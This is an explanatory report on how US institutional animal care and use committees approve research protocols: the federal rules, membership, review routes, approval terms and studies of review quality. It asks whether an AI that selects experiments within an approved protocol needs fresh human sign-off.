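# Animal-use protocol approval and experiments chosen by AI: what the committee authorizes and where a person must still say yes

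## What does an animal care and use committee approve?

In the United States, scientists usually need approval from a committee at their own institution, the institutional animal care and use committee (IACUC), before they start research on live animals. They apply in writing, and the approved application becomes the protocol, which states which animals they may use, for what purpose and by which procedures. Federal agencies write the rules and inspect the institutions, but the committee decides whether to approve each protocol.

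### Two sets of federal rules

The duty to have such a committee comes from two places, and they do not cover the same animals.

One federal law that governs these committees is the Animal Welfare Act, which the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) enforces. Under the definitions in the U.S. Code's *Title 7—Agriculture*, the Act covers any institution or person, except schools below college level, that uses live animals in research and either buys or transports them in commerce or receives federal money for the work. "Animal" here means dogs, cats, monkeys, guinea pigs, hamsters, rabbits and other warm-blooded animals that the department designates. The definition excludes mice, rats and birds bred for research, so the Act doesn't cover ordinary laboratory mice. The committee's detailed duties are in section 2.31 of title 9 of the federal regulations, available online as the eCFR's *Institutional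 Animal Care and Use Committee (IACUC)*.

The other is a condition of funding, the *Public Health Service Policy on Humane Care and Use of Laboratory Animals* (2015) from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of biomedical research. It applies to any live vertebrate, including mice and fish, in work that the Public Health Service conducts or supports. NIH's *Notice of an Update to the OLAW Guidance Disclaimer* (2025) lists the agencies under the Policy as NIH, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the Food and Drug Administration and the biodefense agency BARDA, with NASA, the National Science Foundation and the Department of Veterans Affairs joining by agreement. An institution that wants this funding must first file an Assurance, a written commitment to follow the Policy, with NIH's Office of Laboratory Animal Welfare (OLAW). OLAW's guidance on interpreting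 the Policy is not legally binding, and an institution may use a different approach if it satisfies the Policy without compromising animal welfare.

Federal coverage of laboratory mice therefore depends on who pays. A university team with an NIH grant needs committee approval for every mouse. Neither set of federal rules covers a company that spends its own money on purpose-bred mice, but the company may well have a committee anyway, because of a state law or because it wants accreditation.

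Congress passed the original Animal Welfare Act in 1966. Two laws enacted within five weeks of each other in 1985 introduced the committee requirement. The Health Research Extension Act made NIH require committees at the institutions it funds, and a farm bill added them to the Animal Welfare Act. Since 2002, the Animal Welfare Act has excluded purpose-bred mice, rats and birds. Oversight may change again. *New Animal Research Oversight Office Proposed in President’s FY2027 Budget* (Cobb, 2026) describes a plan for a second federal office, independent of NIH, and reports that the biologists' federation FASEB had asked Congress what gap it would fill.

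### Who sits on the committee

The institution's chief executive appoints the members. The Animal Welfare Act regulations require a chair and at least two other members. One member must be a veterinarian with responsibility for the institution's animals, and another must have no other tie to the institution, not even through a close relative, so that someone represents the wider community. The Policy requires at least five members, including a veterinarian, a practicing scientist with experience of animal research, someone whose main concerns are not scientific (such as a lawyer or a member of the clergy), and someone from outside the institution. One person can fill two of these roles, but the committee must still have at least five members.

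Neither text requires more than one outsider, so a committee can consist almost entirely of colleagues of the scientist whose work it judges. As safeguards, members with a stake in a project may answer questions about it but may not take part in the decision, and the institution's officials cannot approve work without the committee's approval, though they may block work it has approved. A single designated member can approve a protocol unless any member asks for a full meeting.

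### What goes into a protocol

The applicant is the principal investigator, whom the Code of Federal Regulations' *Definition of Terms* (2022) makes responsible "for the design and implementation of research involving animals". Both sets of rules call for nearly the same information from this person:

- the species, and the approximate number of animals;
- the reasons for using animals at all, and for this species in these numbers;
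- a complete description of what will happen to them;
- the steps that will keep pain and discomfort to what the science makes unavoidable, including pain-relieving drugs;
- the method of killing, if there is one.

The *Animal Care and Use Protocol Application* (2025) from UNTHSC, a health sciences campus in Texas, runs to more than thirty pages. The investigator sorts the animals into categories by expected pain, from those that the laboratory only breeds or holds to those that will suffer pain without relief, and must justify the last group separately. The investigator also lists each substance with its route, frequency and range of doses, and gives the maximum number of times that one animal may perform each behavioral test. The form also asks for humane endpoints, which are the signs that will lead the laboratory to end an animal's part in the study early, and a summary of the project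 that a ninth-grader could follow.

### What the committee must find before it says yes

The committee may not approve a protocol simply because the project looks worthwhile. It has to make a set of specific findings, most of which appear in both texts:

- The procedures avoid or minimize discomfort, distress and pain.
- Anything likely to cause more than momentary or slight pain comes with sedation, pain relief or anesthesia, unless the investigator gives a scientific reason in writing for withholding it.
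- Animals that would otherwise be left in severe or chronic pain that nobody can relieve will die painlessly, during the procedure if need be.
- Housing suits the species, and a veterinarian or another trained scientist directs the animals' daily care.
- A qualified veterinarian is available to treat them.
- The people doing the procedures have the training for them.
- The method of killing meets the accepted standard, again unless the investigator justifies an exception in writing.

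The Animal Welfare Act regulations also require the investigator to have considered alternatives to painful procedures and to describe the search for them, to give written assurance that the work does not needlessly repeat earlier experiments, and to consult a veterinarian when planning any painful procedure. The investigator may not use paralyzing drugs without anesthesia. An animal may undergo only one major operation from which it recovers, with exceptions for scientific need, veterinary care and special permission from the USDA. The Policy requires the committee to find the project consistent with the *Guide for the Care and Use of Laboratory Animals*, a standard handbook, or to accept a justification for departing from it.

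The regulations count pain as "more than momentary or slight" when it exceeds what a human being would feel from "injections or other minor procedures". An ordinary injection therefore does not make a procedure painful in the legal sense, although the injected substance might.

Nearly all of these findings concern how people will treat the animals, and by design very few concern which scientific question the animals will serve. The section of the regulations that creates the committee begins by stating that nothing in it lets the committee prescribe methods or set standards for the design or conduct of research, unless a law or another rule specifically allows it. The Health Research Extension Act has a similar clause. The separation is incomplete, because an investigator has to justify the number of animals, which requires discussing experimental design. The general principles that US agencies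 adopted in 1985, which NIH reprints with the Policy, also call for the smallest number of animals that will give valid results and for due regard to the value of the work. A committee can therefore fairly ask why a project needs 300 mice when 100 might do, but the investigator decides which hypothesis to test first.

### How long approval lasts

Approval runs for three years at most. After that the investigator must submit the whole project again and the committee must review it as though it were new, even if nothing has changed. A committee may set a shorter term.

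For work on species covered by the Animal Welfare Act, the USDA used to require a "continuing review" at least once a year. In *AWA Research Facility Registration Updates, Reviews, and Reports* (2021), its Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS) replaced this with the complete review every three years that NIH already used. APHIS published the rule on November 24, 2021, and it took effect on December 27. The three-year requirement is still in force in the July 2026 version of the eCFR.

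Several commenters on the proposal thought three years was too long. They argued that new alternatives to animal use might go unnoticed in the meantime, and that the committee might learn too late that a laboratory had strayed from its protocol. APHIS answered that the yearly review had only checked for significant changes, which already need the committee's prior approval, and that committees would still inspect every six months. It also pointed out that under the old system, a rabbit study with no Public Health Service money, for example, could win approval once and continue indefinitely without another full review.

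That is a good argument for the new review, and a weaker one for dropping the old. Privately funded rabbit work gained a full review that it had never had. A university already under the Policy was doing the three-yearly review before 2021, so for its work the rule only took away a compulsory yearly look. (The Policy still requires some continuing review in between, at intervals that the committee chooses.)

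Once approval has expired, NIH's *Animal Welfare Requirements* bar anyone from charging animal experiments to an NIH grant and require the institution to report work done without approval. ACHE's *Institutional Animal Care and Use Guidelines*, the local rules of a group of health colleges in Arkansas, also list work past the expiry date as noncompliance.

### Protocol, procedure, experiment, trial

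People often use these four words loosely. The federal definitions define an "activity" as the parts of research procedures that involve the care and use of animals, but they don't define "protocol" or "experiment". An invented example will show how this report uses the four words.

Suppose a committee approves a protocol to study how mice learn to link a smell with a reward. The protocol allows 300 mice over three years and describes four procedures, each a kind of thing done to an animal: surgery to place a thin tube in the brain, injection of any of four drugs through the tube up to a stated dose, a smell-learning test, and a method of killing. In an experiment, the investigator gives specific treatments to a specific set of mice to answer a specific question. For example, ten mice get one of the drugs at half the maximum dose, ten get salt water, and the investigator looks at whether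 the drug slows learning. A trial is one presentation of a smell within that experiment. If each mouse does 300 trials a day for ten days, the experiment contains 60,000 trials. The protocol allows enough mice for fifteen experiments of this size.

Everything the protocol allows without further review can be called its envelope. The investigator here could not switch to rats or exceed the stated dose without getting the change approved. Using fewer mice needs no permission, as NIH's *Guidelines for Review and Approval of Animal Activities*, which govern the agency's own laboratories, state explicitly.

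### Gates, monitors and fixed limits

"Human oversight" of an experiment can mean several quite different things, and it is easy to offer one as though it were another.

The committee's approval of a protocol is a human gate, a point where a named person or body must agree before the work may go ahead. In NIH's own laboratories, the investigator may order animals and begin only after written notice of approval goes out.

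A monitor is a check made during or after the work. It can stop or correct the work, but researchers don't have to wait for it before proceeding. The six-monthly inspections are monitors, and so is the committee's power to suspend a project that departs from its approved description, which takes a majority vote at a meeting. Some monitors act much faster. At ACHE, the attending veterinarian, the committee's chair or the responsible official can halt a procedure until the committee meets, and the veterinarian can have a suffering animal killed at once. During a procedure, a veterinarian with that power may well protect the animal better than an approval signed two years earlier, but the veterinarian steps in only after the animal is already being used.

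A fixed limit, such as a maximum dose or a maximum number of tests per animal, is set in advance and applies without anyone deciding the particular case. Some limits are easier to automate than others. Software can block a dose above the maximum. A humane endpoint is also set in advance, but if it consists of signs such as a hunched posture, it works only if a person or a monitoring system is watching the animal.

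A gate prevents the experiment from happening if the person never answers, whereas a monitor lets it continue. A fixed limit does not involve asking anyone.

Suppose the investigator in the smell-learning project lets an AI choose the experiments. The AI reads the results so far and picks the next drug, dose and group of mice. The drug is one of the four, the dose is below the maximum, there are mice left in the allowance, and the protocol has two years to run. The committee approved the protocol a year ago but does not know about this experiment. Does a person have to agree to it before the mice receive the drug?

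## Does approval cover a single experiment or a whole class of them?

Whether a person must agree to the AI's choice depends first on what the committee approved a year earlier. If it approved particular experiments, it has never considered this combination of drug, dose and mice, and someone ought to look at it. If it approved a class of experiments and a number of animals the investigator could use for them, it delegated the choice from the start. The second description fits most US protocols better, but it leaves out the purpose of the project, and it can be badly misleading when the protocol lists the experiments one by one.

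### Ranges and lists

Under the regulations in the eCFR, an application can leave some details open. It must contain a "complete description of the proposed use of the animals", but it need give only the "approximate number" of animals, and the "activity" it describes may run for three years. An investigator can't honestly list three years of experiments in advance, because what is worth doing next depends on the results of the first few, but can describe completely what may happen to an animal.

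NIH's *Sample Animal Study Proposal*, a template that committees may adopt or alter, recommends giving an "acceptable range" for details such as the dose, site and schedule of an injection or the volume of a blood draw. It recommends this so that scientists can use their professional judgment and won't break their own protocol merely because they wrote it too tightly. If the protocol lists a dose of "1 to 5 milligrams per kilogram" instead of "2 milligrams per kilogram", the investigator can give 2.5, or any other dose in the range, and change it the next week without falling out of compliance. Cautious applicants therefore have a good reason to write wide ranges, and the wider the ranges, the more experiments the approval covers.

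The UNTHSC form permits code names for "proprietary or unknown substances" in its table of substances, so a committee there can approve the injection of a compound that it knows only by a code.

### The bar on prescribing research design

Federal law also limits the committee's say over the choice of experiment. In 1985, the U.S. Congress amended the Animal Welfare Act to add that nothing in it authorizes the Secretary of Agriculture to make rules about "the design, outlines, or guidelines of actual research or experimentation". The department's regulations extend this restraint to the committee by barring it from setting standards for the "design, performance, or conduct" of research.

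The relevant statute for an NIH-funded mouse project is *42 U.S.C. § 289d*, which directs NIH to issue guidelines on the treatment of research animals, including pain relief and nursing care. These guidelines "shall not be construed to prescribe methods of research".

These clauses stop a committee from choosing for the investigator. If someone applies to study one drug, the committee can't reply that a different drug would make a better paper. But the clauses don't prove that a committee can only approve a class of experiments. It could ask to see every proposed experiment before it began, and judge the pain and the number of animals in each, without prescribing a design.

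The committee still has some say over experimental design under these clauses. OLAW's *PHS Policy on Humane Care and Use of Laboratory Animals* (2006), a set of answers to frequently asked questions last revised in 2009, leaves scientific merit mainly to the panels of scientists who score NIH grant applications. OLAW did not intend committees to repeat that peer review, but it noted that the criteria they apply refer to "sound research design" and to scientifically valuable research. It added that a study that fails such basic tests wastes animals and so cannot be justified.

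A committee can therefore reject a project because its design is hopeless. But it has no duty to rank the experiments that a sound project might include, and no authority to insist on the best of them.

### Core facilities and umbrella protocols

Core facilities come closest to having a protocol with no experiments in it. A core is a shared laboratory that does specialized work for many research groups, such as brain imaging or producing genetically modified mice. Under the University of Louisville's *Oversight of Core Animal Laboratories* (2009), a policy the committee last approved in 2020, the director of a core should hold a protocol for the procedures its staff carry out. The director writes "not applicable" under the justification of species and under the assurance that the work doesn't duplicate earlier studies. In the section on experimental groups, the director should not describe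 the experiments that will use the core.

No scientist can run an experiment under the core's protocol alone, even though it appears to cover procedures for any purpose. Each user needs a separate project protocol, and the core must log that protocol's number, the user's name and the date. Louisville also requires users to describe pain relief in their own protocols rather than the core's, even when the core's staff give the drugs. A study's goals can affect which painkillers are acceptable, and the committee wants to judge that project by project.

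Albert Einstein College of Medicine's *Animal Studies Performed by Core Service Laboratories* (2009) splits the work in the same way, with the standard procedures in the core's protocol and the scientific rationale and number of animals in the investigator's. The core's director must also sign the investigator's application before it goes to the committee, and must later authorize the study to begin, taking full responsibility for the animals while they are in the core. A person must therefore approve each study, but only because of a local policy. The director runs the equipment, and the policy does not require the director to judge whether the research question justifies using the mice.

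Adding a small study can be quick once the committee has approved a core facility's procedures. Albert Einstein College of Medicine's *Use of Designated Member Review for Animal Protocols* lets a scientist add a pilot study through a core by designated-member review if the core's protocol already contains every procedure. UConn Health's *Collaborative Research and Animal Protocols* requires more documentation, because investigators must describe the core's procedures clearly in their own protocols.

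OLAW sets the limit on all such arrangements. Asked whether "blanket protocols" can spare investigators from describing the same procedures repeatedly, OLAW answered that a committee must review work "on a project-specific basis", considering its aims, the alternatives and the steps to reduce pain. For routine techniques, such as immunizing an animal to produce antibodies, the committee may approve a standard written procedure that investigators then cite. The guidance dates from 2009, but NIH's *Protocol Review Resources* page, updated in October 2026, still lists the question among the questions answered there.

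A project is wider than one experiment and may be wider than one grant, but it is much narrower than "anything these procedures can do". UMass Chan's *Proposal-Protocol Congruency FAQs* describe a system in which one protocol can serve several grants and one grant can draw on several protocols. The medical school has tended to encourage protocols that cover more than one grant.

The word "umbrella" doesn't reliably indicate what an approval covers. Vanderbilt University Medical Center tells its scientists that the committee "does not issue protocol umbrellas", but it lets them attach an existing protocol to more than one grant if they add no animals or new procedures. The committee must still review all the work in the grant proposal. The University of Iowa gives some large grants an "Overall" protocol, which, despite its name, describes no animal work. It is used to administer the grant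 money, and each project that uses animals has its own approval.

### What three application forms ask about experiments

The case that approval covers a class of experiments looks strong so far, but most application forms include some questions about experiments, and a few include many. NIH acknowledges "great variation in the length, format, content, and use of these forms", so generalizing from one is risky. The comparison below adds a January 2026 form from Puerto Rico, the Molecular Sciences Research Center's *Required Documentation for the Animal Use Application Form*.

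| | NIH sample form | UNTHSC | Molecular Sciences Research Center |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doses | Recommends an acceptable range | Dose range for each substance | Dose or concentration, route and schedule for each substance |
| Number of animals | By year, with a total | By species and pain category, with a total | By year and sex, with a total |
| Reason for the number | Minimum for valid statistics; power analysis "when possible" | Minimum for valid statistics | Minimum for valid statistics; power analysis "when possible" |
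| Experimental design | Brief explanation, with an animal's course from entry to endpoint | Overall rationale; no separate table of groups | Animal groups, treatment groups and the course from entry to endpoint |

The Puerto Rican form is the most demanding about design. Applicants must submit a separate protocol for each project and state whether anyone has already performed "the experiments in this Protocol", a question that makes sense only if they have some experiments in mind. At UNTHSC, by contrast, the investigator could fill in the form procedure by procedure. Applicants may attach a flow chart and must explain how their behavioral tests relate to one another, but the form has no table showing which mice get which drug. The instructions on animal numbers also let the investigator count animals for practicing techniques and for "unforeseen circumstances".

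The row on numbers matters most here. A power analysis calculates how many animals an experiment needs to have a good chance of detecting an effect of a given size. It requires a specific comparison between groups of animals on a specific outcome, so an investigator who supplies one has shown the committee at least one real experiment. But the investigator can calculate the group size for one typical comparison and multiply it by the number of groups. The committee has then approved a group size and a total, while the remaining comparisons are still undecided.

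*A Novel Approach to the Design and Sample Size Planning* (2026) describes animal experiments as often purely exploratory, with many groups of very few animals. Its first author, who has sat on an animal ethics committee, reports that in their experience the groups outnumber the animals in each group more often than not. When an experiment has no single hypothesis to test, it is hard to say what its power analysis should be about.

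### Matching the protocol to the grant

NIH's requirement that the protocol match the grant could in principle tie approval to specific experiments, because the grant application describes the research NIH is paying for. NIH will delay an award until the institution verifies that its committee has approved the animal work in the application. Universities call the comparison of protocol and grant a congruence review.

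In practice the check is loose. In a notice meant to reduce paperwork, NIH (2021) explained that the institution, not the committee, is responsible for the check, so a grants office can do it. No one has to compare the grant application and the animal protocol side by side, and reading a well-written vertebrate animals section of the application may be nearly enough. The institution checks before the first award and again when it applies to renew the grant, but it need not check in between, even if the scope of the project changes.

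The same notice lets investigators change a project's methodology and approach afterwards without first asking NIH's grants managers, although a change in scope needs the agency's approval. For the fourth and fifth years of a grant, which fall after the protocol expires, they may give the committee "only a brief description" and fill in the details later. NIH explains that "the scientific enterprise is not static".

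Some commenters on NIH's plans wanted to abolish congruence review, the check that a grant matches the approved protocol, because they said it does nothing for animal welfare or research integrity. NIH called that a misconception, and it has a point. If a grant pays for brain surgery on mice and the committee has approved only blood draws, the review should reveal the mismatch before any money is released. But the review ties the money to a purpose and to kinds of procedure, so the grant and protocol still match if a laboratory tests its fourth drug before its second.

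### An invented protocol with 570 possible experiments

A made-up example shows how much can remain open. Suppose a laboratory studies epilepsy in mice and wants to know whether gene therapy can reduce seizures. Its protocol allows:

- 19 gene-therapy vectors, which are modified viruses that carry a gene into cells;
- 3 places in the brain to inject them;
- 5 doses;
- 2 survival times, meaning how long a mouse lives after the injection before the laboratory examines its brain.

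That makes 19 × 3 × 5 × 2 = 570 combinations. At ten mice each, testing them all would take 5,700 mice. The committee has approved 600, enough for 60 combinations, or about one in ten. If one group in six were a control that received an empty vector, the laboratory could test only 50. There are roughly 10^82 ways to pick 60 combinations out of 570, and if the application consists only of the four lists and a total, the approval covers any of these selections.

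Before approving the lists, a careful committee should look for the worst combination, probably the highest dose in the most delicate part of the brain with the longer survival time, and ask whether it would be tolerable. Suppose the committee decides that the top two doses are too dangerous at one of the three sites. That removes 19 × 2 × 2 = 76 combinations and leaves 494. This may spare some mice a good deal of suffering, but the laboratory has mice for only 60 combinations, so most of the selection still has to be made.

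Now suppose the investigator had proposed the same lists and the same 600 mice but planned the work in stages. The laboratory first tests all 19 vectors at one site, one dose and one survival time, which takes 190 mice. It then tests the four vectors that reduced seizures most at the same site, with every dose and both survival times. Four of these 40 combinations have already been tested, so the remaining 36 take 360 mice. The last 50 mice go to five groups that receive the best vector at the other two sites.

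The committee still doesn't know which four vectors will go forward, and neither does anyone else, but it has approved a rule for choosing them. Suppose an AI then uses forty mice to test the vector that did worst in the first stage, at a site meant only for the winner. Every value is within its range, but the AI has still departed from what the committee read. Whether the laboratory then needs fresh approval depends on the rules for changing a protocol. Under the first application, using the same forty mice this way would have raised no question.

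The size of the class depends heavily on how the investigator wrote the protocol, and an investigator who expects to let software make the choices has a strong reason to submit the four lists.

### How much reviewers know about the design

Reviewers might still in effect approve particular experiments, if they look closely at the science whatever is written on the form. The best evidence on this comes from Switzerland, where the authorities license animal experiments by weighing the harm to the animals against the expected knowledge. They therefore have more reason than a US committee to care whether an experiment will give a trustworthy answer.

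Vogt, Reichlin and colleagues (2016), in *Authorization of Animal Experiments Is Based on Confidence Rather than Evidence*, looked for seven standard protections against biased results in 1,277 applications that Swiss authorities had approved in 2008, 2010 and 2012. Applicants named a primary outcome, the main thing the experiment would measure, in 18.5% of applications. They described random assignment of animals to groups in 12.6%, a sample size calculation in 7.9%, blinding (the person who judges the outcome doesn't know which treatment an animal received) in 3.2%, and a statistical analysis plan in 2.4%. The other two, hiding the order of assignment and setting rules for excluding animals, appeared in fewer than a fifth of applications. In 711 applications, or 55.7%, applicants described none of the seven.

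Applications for laboratory rodents did worse on several measures. For example, random assignment appeared in 8.8% of them, compared with 46% of applications for cats, dogs, rabbits and primates.

Leaving a precaution out of an application doesn't prove that the laboratory left it out of the experiment. Vogt and colleagues checked 50 papers from these projects and found reporting nearly as sparse as in the applications, with 23 papers describing none of the seven precautions. Applications that described more precautions tended to lead to papers that did too, but the correlation was weak (0.34), and a paper can also omit a precaution that the laboratory took. A more innocent explanation for part of the gap is that applicants mostly answered what the form asked. Their median score was 0.8 out of 1 on six items that the Swiss form explicitly asked for.

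Even if the innocent explanation is correct, the reviewers still approved the projects without this information. Vogt and colleagues concluded that authorities may often rely on "implicit confidence rather than explicit evidence of scientific rigor". They suggested turning the licensing systems that many countries already have into a form of preregistration, in which scientists record their design before they begin. That would tie approval much more closely to the individual experiment.

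The applications are now at least fourteen years old, and practice was already changing when they were submitted. The share with a sample-size calculation rose from 5.6% in 2008 to 10.5% in 2012. Few people have been able to examine such applications since. Kimmelman, in *The PLOS Biology XV Collection*, highlighted the Swiss study because these reviews normally take place in private.

The available newer studies point the same way, though they address somewhat different questions. In Sweden, Jörgensen, Lindsjö and colleagues (2021), in *Reviewing the Review*, scored 18 applications and decisions against the legal requirements and found several problems. The same group examined another selection of applications in *Approved Ambiguities* (Jörgensen, Weber and colleagues, 2025). They argue that a committee can't carry out the review the law requires if it can't weigh harm against benefit or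 assess efforts to replace, reduce and refine animal use. Milford, De Clercq and colleagues (2025), in *How animal ethics committees make decisions*, searched more than eleven years of research for studies of these committees, including American ones, and found only twelve. Those studies showed deficits in how committees assess replacement, reduction and refinement or weigh harms and benefits.

None of these studies counted what US protocols contain. But if Swiss officials often approved work without learning what its main outcome would be, even though they must weigh the value of the knowledge, it would be surprising if US committees routinely considered a particular experiment when approving a protocol.

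### A class with a budget of animals

"Authorization of a class with a budget of animals" accurately describes the approval of a protocol made of lists, ranges and a total number of animals. In the epilepsy example, the committee has decided how people may treat 600 mice, but not which 60 combinations are worth trying.

Approval doesn't extend to every experiment that uses the approved procedures, because it also depends on the purpose of the research. Suppose the epilepsy laboratory notices that one of its vectors makes mice eat less, and starts a study of appetite with the same injections, doses and survival times. The mice would experience no difference. But the committee accepted the use of animals, and the search for alternatives, for a project on epilepsy. Its approval doesn't cover the appetite study, even though the procedures are the same.

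"Budget" is also too loose a word, because approved animals are not interchangeable the way money is. An investigator at UNTHSC who moved forty mice from the mildest pain category to the category of unrelieved pain would stay within the total but exceed what the committee had approved. The reason for the number matters too. If the committee accepted 600 mice because each comparison needs ten, an AI that ran 300 groups of two would stay within the total, but its experiments would no longer fit the reason the committee accepted that number.

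When a protocol describes each experiment, including its groups, their sizes and the order of the work, the approval is close to what most people imagine when they hear that a committee has approved an experiment. Federal rules neither prevent nor require this level of detail, though the local form may require it.

In the smell-learning project, the AI's experiment is therefore within the approval if it serves the aim the committee reviewed and follows any design set out in the application. If the application gave four drugs, a maximum dose and 300 mice, but no further detail of the design, the committee has already accepted that these mice may receive this drug, but none of its members has considered whether this experiment is a good use of them.

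## How many people read a protocol before it is approved?

By law, a protocol can be approved after only one committee member has read it. Federal rules offer two ways to approve a protocol, and only one involves a meeting, so the committee that approved the smell-learning project may never have discussed it. NIH's *Request for Information (RFI) on Flexibilities for Streamlining IACUC Review of Protocols* (2023), which sought comments on ways to speed up review, describes the two as "equally valid".

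### Full committee review

In full committee review, the members meet and vote. All of them must have access to the protocol beforehand. A majority of the committee's voting members must be present to form a quorum, and approval takes a majority of that quorum. In NIH's own laboratories, a member with a stake in the project must leave before the final discussion and vote, and doesn't count toward the quorum. The committee can approve the protocol, require changes first or withhold approval. If it withholds approval, federal regulations require it to give the investigator written reasons and a chance to respond.

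A "full" review can involve few people. Hansen, Goodman and Chandna (2012), in *Analysis of Animal Research Ethics Committee Membership at American Institutions*, found an average of 23 members on the committees of 21 leading research institutions. Twelve members make a quorum on a committee of that size, and if only twelve attend, seven votes are enough to approve a protocol. The Policy allows committees as small as five members, where three make a quorum and two votes can be enough.

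### Designated-member review

The other route does without the meeting:

1. Every member receives a list of the proposed projects and has access to a written description of each.
2. Any member can call for full committee review, and the protocol must then go to a meeting.
3. If nobody does, the chair names one or more qualified members to review it.
4. The reviewer approves the protocol, requires changes before approving it, or refers it to the full committee.

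A designated reviewer can approve a protocol alone, and the committee doesn't need to approve it again. The reviewer can't withhold approval, so a reviewer who thinks a protocol should be refused has to send it to a committee meeting, where the majority decides.

If the chair names several reviewers, they must all review the same version and be unanimous. If one asks for changes, the others must know about them and agree to them. As a way to make review more efficient, NIH points out that a chair can avoid all three requirements by naming a single reviewer. This saves work, but fewer people review the protocol.

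When only one person reviews a protocol, it matters a good deal whom the chair chooses. At the University of Mississippi, the chair chooses by rotation and expertise from members without a conflict of interest. Hansen and colleagues, two of whom worked for the campaign group People for the Ethical Treatment of Animals, reported that 92.6% of chairs in their sample were themselves animal researchers. Such chairs may still choose well, since a reviewer has to understand the procedures, but the one reader may not come from outside the field.

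The only reviewer may be an alternate member. *A Member by Any Other Name is…an Alternate?* (Danridge, Greer and colleagues, 2023) discusses an invented university where designated-member review is the default and an alternate is the only reviewer of a new protocol. She has doubts and sends it to the full committee. This angers the investigator, who is waiting for his grant money. OLAW replied that a chair may use an alternate only when a regular member is unavailable, but that an alternate assigned a review has the same powers as a regular member, including the power to send the protocol to the full committee.

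### The 1990 letter against "provisional approval"

The order of the steps gives every member a chance to object before anyone touches an animal. McCarthy and Miller (1990), who ran the federal office that preceded OLAW and its animal welfare division, wrote to institutions after site visits showed that some were reversing the order, a practice often called "provisional approval". Designated reviewers were approving protocols, and laboratories were starting work, before all the members had had a chance to ask for a full review.

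McCarthy and Miller told institutions that this was contrary to the Policy and noted that the Animal Welfare Act regulations contain the same requirement. They called the opportunity to object "an important safeguard of the well-being of animals". NIH still cites the letter. A designated reviewer may now start reading while the other members decide whether to call for a meeting, but may not finalize the decision until those members have had reasonable time to respond.

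### Designated review after a meeting

The two routes can also be combined. A committee often likes a project in general but wants something fixed, such as a missing detail about pain relief. NIH's *Guidance to IACUCs Regarding Use of Designated Member Review* (NOT-OD-09-035, 2009) sets out when a designated member can check the revised protocol, which avoids waiting another month for the next meeting.

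If every member is at the meeting, they can all agree to send the revised protocol to a designated reviewer. If some are absent, those present can do this by unanimous vote, but only if all members agreed in advance to allow it. Without that agreement, the committee must make the revised protocol available to every member, and can use a designated reviewer only if nobody calls for another full review. Even with the agreement, any member can ask to see the revised protocol or send it back to a meeting.

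NIH doesn't recognize "approved pending modification", so the investigator has no approval until the day the designated reviewer accepts the revised protocol. Institutions must report any animal work done before that date as serious noncompliance.

Local committees still follow this guidance closely. Texas A&M University-San Antonio's *Statement on Use of Designated Member Review* (2025) reproduces much of it word for word. The University of Rhode Island's *Use of Designated Member Review (DMR) Subsequent to Full Committee Review (FCR)* (2013, revised December 2025) requires every member to sign the advance agreement, although NIH said in 2023 that signatures were unnecessary.

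### Members who don't reply

The chance to call for a meeting is a safeguard only if members use it. NIH accepts "silent assent", in which a member who hasn't answered by a deadline counts as agreeing to designated review, without a meeting. In a 2023 notice, NIH suggested that a committee might shorten the deadline, for example from seven business days to three.

Universities set their own deadlines for requesting a full review. Saginaw Valley State University puts one class of protocols on a weekly list for the members and assigns two reviewers, one of them the attending veterinarian. If nobody calls for a full review within five working days, "the protocol is approved". The University of Southern Mississippi's *Designated Reviewer Process* gives members four working days. It also lets an investigator who dislikes the reviewers' changes take the protocol to the full committee.

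The University of Maryland Eastern Shore's *Policy governing Full Committee Review (FCR) and Designated Member Review (DMR)* (2024) is more cautious. The committee normally reviews protocols at a meeting and considers designated review only when an investigator can't wait for the next one. Members then have five working days to demand a full review in writing. Even if none does, the policy calls for a review at a meeting after the designated member has finished, which federal guidance doesn't require.

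In April 2023 OLAW updated its guidance to say that a member may call for a full review at any time until the protocol is approved, even after the deadline for doing so has passed. COGR's *Response to Request for Information (RFI) on Flexibilities for Streamlining IACUC Review* (2023), from an association of more than 200 research universities and medical institutions, objected that this "completely undercut" the idea of a deadline. COGR is right, but a member who reads the protocol late may be only the second person on the committee to read it, and it seems odd to refuse that member a full review to save the investigator a delay.

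COGR also complained that most of the proposed flexibilities just restated what committees could already do. No final version seems to have followed. The University of California's *NIH Office of Laboratory Animal Welfare (OLAW) Notices*, a list with entries as late as December 2025, includes no new guidance on protocol review since the 2023 request.

### How often committees use each route

There seems to be no national count of how many protocols go to a committee meeting. Federal rules don't require a meeting for painful or invasive work, so the share of protocols that get one depends on local policy and on whether members ask for it.

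UConn Health's *Methods of Reviewing Protocols* (2026) sorts protocols by species, expected pain and invasiveness. A designated member can review injections, routine blood collection and minor surgery in species that the USDA doesn't regulate. Survival surgery, an operation the animal wakes up from, goes to the full committee, as do food restriction and work in the two higher pain categories. At UConn Health, the smell-learning project would go to a full committee meeting because its mice recover from surgery to place a tube in the brain.

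A new protocol at Indiana University might not go to a full committee meeting. The university's *Research Compliance Activity and Turn-Around-Time (TAT) Summary Report* for the year to June 2025 gives processing times for new studies and amendments under designated-member review at the Bloomington campus, but zeros under full committee review. The Indianapolis figures show the same pattern. The tables record days rather than numbers of protocols, but the zeros probably mean that no new study went through a full meeting in the quarters shown. Designated-member review still took time, with a median of 28 to 55 days from submission to approval for new studies, depending on the campus and quarter.

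Washington University in St. Louis's *IACUC Metrics* for fiscal 2022 lists 221 approved protocols and 1,977 approved amendments, about nine amendments per protocol. It does not separate the two review routes. Many of the amendments will have gone through administrative handling or veterinary verification, which are separate from designated review.

The 221 protocols alone come to more than four a week. If each were as long as the thirty-page UNTHSC form, a member who read them all would read over 120 pages a week on top of a regular job. The rules require that members have access to the protocols, but a member's silence is not reliable evidence that they read them.

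During the pandemic, NIH told committees they could meet as rarely as once every six months and make more use of designated review, so a committee could keep approving work for half a year without meeting.

### Fifty committees and 150 protocols

Whether the number of readers matters depends partly on how good the review is. The best-known test of review quality is *Reliability of protocol reviews for animal research* (Plous and Herzog, *Science*, 2001), which recruited a random sample of 50 US committees. Each committee supplied three protocols on animal behavior that it had recently reviewed, and another committee in the sample reviewed them again, so each of the 150 protocols received two decisions.

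When one committee disapproved a protocol, the other had usually approved it. *The institutional review board is an impediment to human research*, an opinion article that criticizes the system, quotes the finding that reviews "did not exceed chance levels of intercommittee agreement", whether or not the research involved painful or terminal procedures. Reviewers also criticized 61% of the protocols for being hard to understand, having poor designs and procedures, or giving unconvincing reasons for the type and number of animals.

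The lack of correlation is less serious than it sounds. According to Hansen and colleagues, the committees in the study had approved 98% of their own protocols. If that rate applies to the 150, the home committees had turned down only about three, so almost no pattern of decisions by the second committee could have produced a strong correlation.

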